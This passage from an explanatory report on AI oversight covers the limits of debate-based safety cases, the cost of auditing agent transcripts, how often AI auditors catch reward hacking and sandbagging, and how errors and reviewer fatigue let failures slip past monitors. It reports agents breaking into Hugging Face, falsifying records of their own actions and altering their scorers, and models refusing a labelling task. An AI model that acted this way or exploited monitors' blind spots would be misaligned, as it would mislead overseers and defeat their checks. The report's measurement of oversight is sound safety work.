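The safety case doesn't settle this question because it doesn't cover superintelligence. Buhl and colleagues assume a model that is only slightly more capable than people, can't manipulate its own training, and would need many bad actions to do serious harm. They write that the low-stakes condition probably won't hold for the most dangerous superhuman systems. This is the strongest support in their paper for Yudkowsky's position, because their method corrects a model after it makes mistakes, and a superintelligence's first serious mistake might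 leave nobody able to correct it.

The paper's strongest argument for Irving's position is that people may not have to oversee a superintelligence directly. An early, less capable system could do essential alignment research under careful restrictions, and debate would only have to keep that system's error rate low. The researchers also hope to extend the method to higher stakes by having the model debate possible actions before taking any, though they are far from confident that this will work.

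Both men could accept that the current argument is too weak to rely on, since Irving and his co-authors say so. The two seem to disagree about whether existing institutions can fill the gaps before someone builds a system with no low-stakes uses.

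## What oversight costs at scale and how its misses can be measured

Buhl and colleagues' safety case relies on checking everything the model does. An investigation in August 2026 gives some idea of how much material that can involve. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Two staff members of METR, which independently evaluates AI models, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' behavior.

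For *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) had about 1,300 agent transcripts, often many millions of tokens long, and 1.2 million entries from a message board the agents had used. Even at one million tokens per transcript, one person working full-time would need about 30 years to read all the transcripts. They had other agents, running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, do most of the reading. This used about $400,000 worth of model time, or roughly $300 per transcript.

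### How the investigators checked their AI readers

The investigators call these agents "often unreliable". One left a large amount of data out of a draft figure, and nobody noticed for some time. Another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. The agents also tended to adopt the viewpoint of whichever agent they were reading about. In one case, an agent described plainly deceptive behavior without making clear that it was deceptive. When the investigators had a second agent review that case, it suggested that the first had made the behavior sound too serious.

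GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the two models involved in the break-in. The investigators did not notice it lying in its analysis, but they aren't confident they would have noticed if it had lied.

The AI readers wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis, more than three people could absorb in six days. The investigators ran twelve searches of the transcripts for particular kinds of behavior, but for some searches they did not have time to read much of the results.

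They checked what they could by hand and tested two parts of the work more systematically. To find out whether important transcripts were missing, they picked 100 messages at random and had an agent search for the point where each message's author wrote it. The agent found the exact action for 93 messages and a likely author for six more, so the transcripts seem to cover nearly all the agents that used the board.

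The other test checked estimates of when individual actions happened. The transcripts did not record these times, so the investigators estimated them from nearby actions that happened to reveal the time. They then hid about 139,000 known times and estimated them the same way. The median error was 12 seconds, and the largest was about nine hours. Because known times tend to occur close together, this mostly tested easy cases. The investigators therefore also asked OpenAI for the true times of 20 actions, and their estimates were accurate to within a few minutes.

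Both tests had something to compare the results with, but the investigators had no such check on how often their AI readers overlooked something. One search found 96 transcripts in which agents had falsified the record of their own actions, and the investigators later came across several more that it had missed. Wijk and colleagues expect the true number to be somewhat higher, but a few chance discoveries aren't enough to estimate how much higher.

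### A test of AI auditors

Measuring what an auditor misses requires transcripts whose correct labels are already known. METR (2025) built a collection of these, called MALT, after it began using AI monitors and had no ground truth to test them on. Human reviewers labeled agents' transcripts for reward hacking and sandbagging (hiding an ability). The collection also includes many runs that reviewers confirmed were harmless.

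In *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, Hall and Thompson (2026) repeated METR's test with newer models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 4.8. At a 5% false alarm rate, the best auditors caught nearly all of the reward hacking and about 80% of the sandbagging. Catching more meant accepting more false alarms. Hall and Thompson conclude that such auditors are very useful for estimating how common misbehavior is, but not for tasks that require catching nearly every case.

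The high score on reward hacking may partly reflect how openly the agents cheated. In one transcript, which every auditor flagged, OpenAI's o3 model altered the function that scored its work and wrote in its reasoning that the scorer would now accept every submission. The sandbagging cases are mostly artificial, since their makers told a model to sabotage a task and then removed the instruction from its reasoning. Because human reviewers supplied the labels, the test also excludes any misbehavior they overlooked.

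Two strong models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5, refused to label the transcripts. Hall and Thompson suspect that a different prompt would have avoided the refusals, but they kept METR's wording so that the results would be comparable. A company that plans to use a new model as an auditor would also need to check whether the model refuses the task.

### What 100,000 outputs a day would involve

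A hypothetical company's models produce 100,000 outputs a day, about the number of outside code changes that OpenAI's reviewer handled daily in late 2025. A misleading error appears in 2% of the outputs. An AI critic flags 60% of the errors and 5% of the sound outputs, and a person spends ten minutes on each flag.

The critic flags 1,200 of the 2,000 errors and misses 800. It also flags 4,900 of the 98,000 sound outputs. That makes 6,100 flags a day, and about one in five marks a real error. Checking them all takes 1,017 hours. If each person can check flags for six hours a day, the company needs about 170 people.

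Compared with no oversight, this cuts the share of wrong outputs among those that pass from 2% to 0.85%. It also takes far less human time than having people read every output, which would take nearly 17,000 hours at ten minutes each. But ten minutes is optimistic for hard material. At the fifty minutes or so that OpenAI's contractors typically needed per program, reviewing the flagged outputs alone would take about 5,100 hours.

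The critic's own cost depends on how much it has to read. Reviewing 100,000 outputs a day would cost $30,000 at 30 cents each, roughly what Litvak paid to have GPT-5.5 review a psychology paper. At $300 each, the cost per transcript of the Hugging Face investigation, it would cost $30 million. A full debate costs more to train for than a single critique and gives the judge more to read. Elasky and colleagues' results suggest that neither helps much unless the critic is better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones.

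The next table changes only the share of errors that the critic catches.

| Errors caught | Flags per day | Flags that are real | Hours of checking | Errors missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5,100 | 4% | 850 | 1,800 |
| 30% | 5,500 | 11% | 917 | 1,400 |
| 60% | 6,100 | 20% | 1,017 | 800 |
| 90% | 6,700 | 27% | 1,117 | 200 |

A critic that catches 90% of errors creates only about a third more work than one that catches 10%, because most of the work comes from false alarms. A manager who looked only at the workload could therefore mistake a poor critic for a good one.

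A company usually can't raise the catch rate without also raising the false alarm rate. If catching 90% of the errors meant flagging 20% of the sound outputs, there would be 21,400 flags, which would take about 3,570 hours to check. Each of the 600 additional errors caught would take more than four additional hours of checking.

Reducing false alarms saves much more. If the critic flagged 0.5% of sound outputs instead of 5%, checking would take 282 hours, and 71% of the flags would be real. Training may achieve a similar reduction. The auditor that Rosu and Wang trained scored above 99 out of 100 for avoiding false alarms, though it was looking for planted behaviors.

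A company that knows both of its critic's rates can work out how common errors are from the number of flags, without checking any of them:

share of outputs with errors = (share flagged − false alarm rate) / (catch rate − false alarm rate)

In this example, the estimated share of outputs that contain errors is (6.1% − 5%) / (60% − 5%), or 2%. An auditor can therefore be useful for estimating how common a problem is even when most of its flags are wrong. But the estimate is very sensitive to the false alarm and catch rates. With the same number of flags, it would be 1.1% if the true false alarm rate were 5.5%, or 4.4% if the true catch rate were 30%.

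Checking the flags shows which are false alarms, but it doesn't reveal the catch rate. The 1,200 confirmed errors could be 60% of 2,000 errors, 30% of 4,000 or 10% of 12,000. The company would miss 800 errors a day in the first case and 10,800 in the last.

### Estimating how many errors get through

#### Expert audits

The most direct method is to have experts examine a random sample of the outputs that passed. If 1 in 1,000 of these were wrong, the chance of finding no errors in a sample of n would be

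0.999ⁿ

This falls to 5% when n is about 3,000. If experts examine 3,000 outputs and find no errors, the company can say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 1 in 1,000, which could still mean up to 94 missed errors a day. To support a rate below 1 in 10,000, the experts would have to examine about 30,000 outputs without finding an error.

At the hypothetical company, 0.85% of the passed outputs are wrong, so experts would find about 26 errors in a sample of 3,000. Allowing for chance, they could estimate that the critic misses roughly 530 to 1,190 errors a day and catches between 50% and 69% of all errors. The estimate is rough, but it would rule out a catch rate of only 10%.

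Auditing is slow because the experts have no flags showing them where to look. At fifty minutes per output, the sample would take 2,500 hours, about two and a half times as long as checking a day's flags. The company wouldn't need a daily audit, but it would have to repeat the audit whenever the model or the critic changed substantially.

A bigger problem is that experts also miss misleading errors. If auditors recognize only half of the errors they see, a clean sample of 3,000 supports a rate below 1 in 500, not 1 in 1,000. Auditors can do better than ordinary reviewers if they have tests, original data and more time, but they still can't count errors they don't recognize.

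Experts can find more errors by reading the most suspicious cases first. In Anthropic's test of three models built to commit sabotage, its AI auditor exposed only one without help. A person caught the other two by reading some of the transcripts that had received the highest scores for worrying behavior. This is a good way to find problems, but measuring how common they are requires a random sample. It also works only if the auditor rates the bad cases as at least somewhat suspicious, which it may not do for the most misleading errors.

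#### Planted errors

Planting errors is cheaper because the company already knows the answers. If it plants 200 errors in the day's work and the critic flags 120 of them, the catch rate is 60%, give or take about 7 percentage points. The method also tests whether human reviewers dismiss correct flags. The company only has to remove the planted errors before anyone uses the outputs.

Planted errors may be easier to find than a model's own, in which case the company would underestimate how many errors it missed. Suppose the critic catches 80% of the planted errors but only 60% of the model's own. The company would calculate from its 1,200 confirmed errors that there were 1,500 in total and that it had missed 300, when it had actually missed 800. If the model is also learning from the reviewers' verdicts, the difference could grow over time.

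#### Collections with expert labels

A company can also test its critic on a published collection in which experts have marked the flaws, such as Recchia and colleagues' FindTheFlaws. This costs little, and everyone who uses the collection can compare critics on the same cases. MALT is a similar collection for agents' behavior.

But these collections contain other people's tasks, which may differ from the ones a user needs checked, and often the mistakes of older models. A critic that catches 80% of the flaws in a set of medical answers might catch far fewer in a company's own code. The marked flaws also include only those the experts noticed, and once a collection is public, developers may train models on it, deliberately or not. These collections are therefore better for ruling out poor critics than for predicting how many errors a good one will miss in use.

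#### Comparing two critics

A company could also try to estimate its misses by running two critics and counting how often they find the same errors. If the two work independently, the total is roughly

errors found by the first × errors found by the second / errors found by both

But critics often share blind spots. Suppose the two critics each find 1,200 of the 2,000 errors, and 1,000 of these are the same. The formula gives a total of 1,440. Since the critics have found 1,400 different errors, the company would think it had missed 40 when it had missed 600.

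### The people who check

The invented company needs 170 people who know enough to judge a flag and stay alert even though four out of five flags are false. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that doing this work makes people worse at it. They build on Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 observation that the more an automated system does, the less practice its operators get and the less able they are to step in when it fails.

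People who have to approve one request after another can stop paying attention to what they are approving. People who hand a task over to AI can gradually lose the skill they would need to judge the result. Beginners may never acquire that skill, so the supply of experts could shrink while the need for them grows.

Reviewer fatigue is easy to miss in a company's statistics. If tired reviewers wrongly dismiss 20% of the real flags, 240 more errors get through each day, for a total of 1,040. The reviewers would also finish sooner, and the critic would seem to raise more false alarms. The company might reasonably respond by making the critic less sensitive, which would let even more errors through.

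Mitchell and colleagues point out that the effect can reinforce itself if developers train on people's approvals. A tired reviewer is more likely to approve a plan that is confident and easy to skim, so the model learns to write such plans, which reviewers then check less carefully. This is the problem Wen and colleagues studied, except that the judge also gets worse over time.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* is a position paper, not an experiment, and much of its evidence comes from self-reports or from older kinds of automation. The researchers address the objection that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. They argue that judging a search result is far easier than following an agent as it carries out a long plan. The distinction is fair, but it doesn't establish how quickly reviewers lose their skills or how many more errors they miss as a result.

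*Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a more recent study of people who oversee AI agents, supports parts of the argument. Participants said that their attention often wandered while the agent worked, and that sometimes they hadn't noticed at the time. One described their coding skills as "getting rusty". But participants also chose to check less when little was at stake or when they had good reason to trust the AI, which can be a sensible use of limited time.

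The same study casts doubt on one remedy Mitchell and colleagues propose, which is to watch for warning signs such as faster reviews or fewer disagreements with the AI. In participants' accounts of how they worked, no single behavior reliably separated good oversight from bad. A fast review might come from a bored reviewer or from an expert who saw the answer at once. Planted errors are a better measure because they directly test whether the reviewer catches mistakes. Mitchell and colleagues suggest giving reviewers who miss too many a break, a different task or more training. They also warn that such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance, and that employers might use the results to judge performance.

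Other proposals aim to keep reviewers' skills from fading by having them regularly do the underlying work without AI, or write down their own view before they see the AI's. Recchia and colleagues' experiment slightly supports the second idea, since its two best scorers had never seen the model's answer. But these measures take time. If each reviewer spent one day in five working without AI, the invented company would need about 210 people instead of 170.

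### When a flag should stop an action

A written output can wait until someone has checked it, but an agent may have to stop mid-task. If the company in the example halted every flagged action, it would interrupt 4,900 sound ones a day, and if it halted none, it would learn about harmful actions only afterward. OpenAI leaves most such decisions to a second agent. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that this agent approves about 99% of the actions that need permission and caught 90.3% of overeager ones in an artificial test.

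Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, propose a rule that adjusts its own strictness. The agent suggests several actions and rates how useful each would be. One option is always a cautious default, such as doing nothing or asking a person. Several overseers, which can be small models or simple checks, then score every option. The penalty for an action is the total difference between its scores and those of the default, and the agent takes the action with the highest value of

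usefulness − λ × penalty

where λ sets how much the overseers' concerns count. For example, deleting some old files might have a usefulness of 10 and a penalty of 4, while asking first has a usefulness of 2 and, as the default, no penalty. The agent deletes the files if λ is below 2 and asks if it is 2 or higher.

After each action, the system records whether it caused harm (1) or not (0) and updates λ:

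new λ = old λ + step size × (harm − target rate)

With a target of 1%, each harmful action raises λ by 0.99 steps and each harmless one lowers it by 0.01. One failure therefore cancels out 99 successes. Adding up all the updates gives

average harm = target rate + (final λ − starting λ) / (step size × number of actions)

The last term shrinks as the number of actions grows, provided λ can't rise forever. If the default is safe, it can't, because a high enough λ makes the agent always choose the default, and λ then starts to fall. The average rate of harm therefore can't stay above the target in the long run, even if someone chooses the hardest possible situations.

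The guarantee is weak at first. Suppose λ starts at zero and moves in steps of 0.1, and the agent always chooses the default once λ reaches 5. The limit on average harm is then about 6% after 1,000 actions and 1.05% after 100,000. Because the rule controls average harm, it is better suited to frequent, minor harms than to a single catastrophic one.

Overman and Bayati tested the method on a modified set of programming tasks, where weaker overseers held back a stronger agent that was deliberately working against them. They also tested it on text-based games, where it greatly reduced unethical actions while the agent still earned its rewards. In both tests, the rate of harm was close to the target.

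The difficulty for misleading errors is that the system must find out after each action whether it did harm. When nobody notices a harmful action, the system records a success and lowers λ, so the agent gets slightly more freedom after a mistake. The rule then holds down only the harm that people notice, and the true rate can be as high as

target rate / share of harmful actions noticed

If the company limits the harmful actions that people notice to 1%, the actual rate is 1.7% when people notice 60% of them and 10% when they notice 10%. An expert audit could estimate the share that people notice, and the company could then set a stricter target, but the audit would still count only the harm that experts can recognize.
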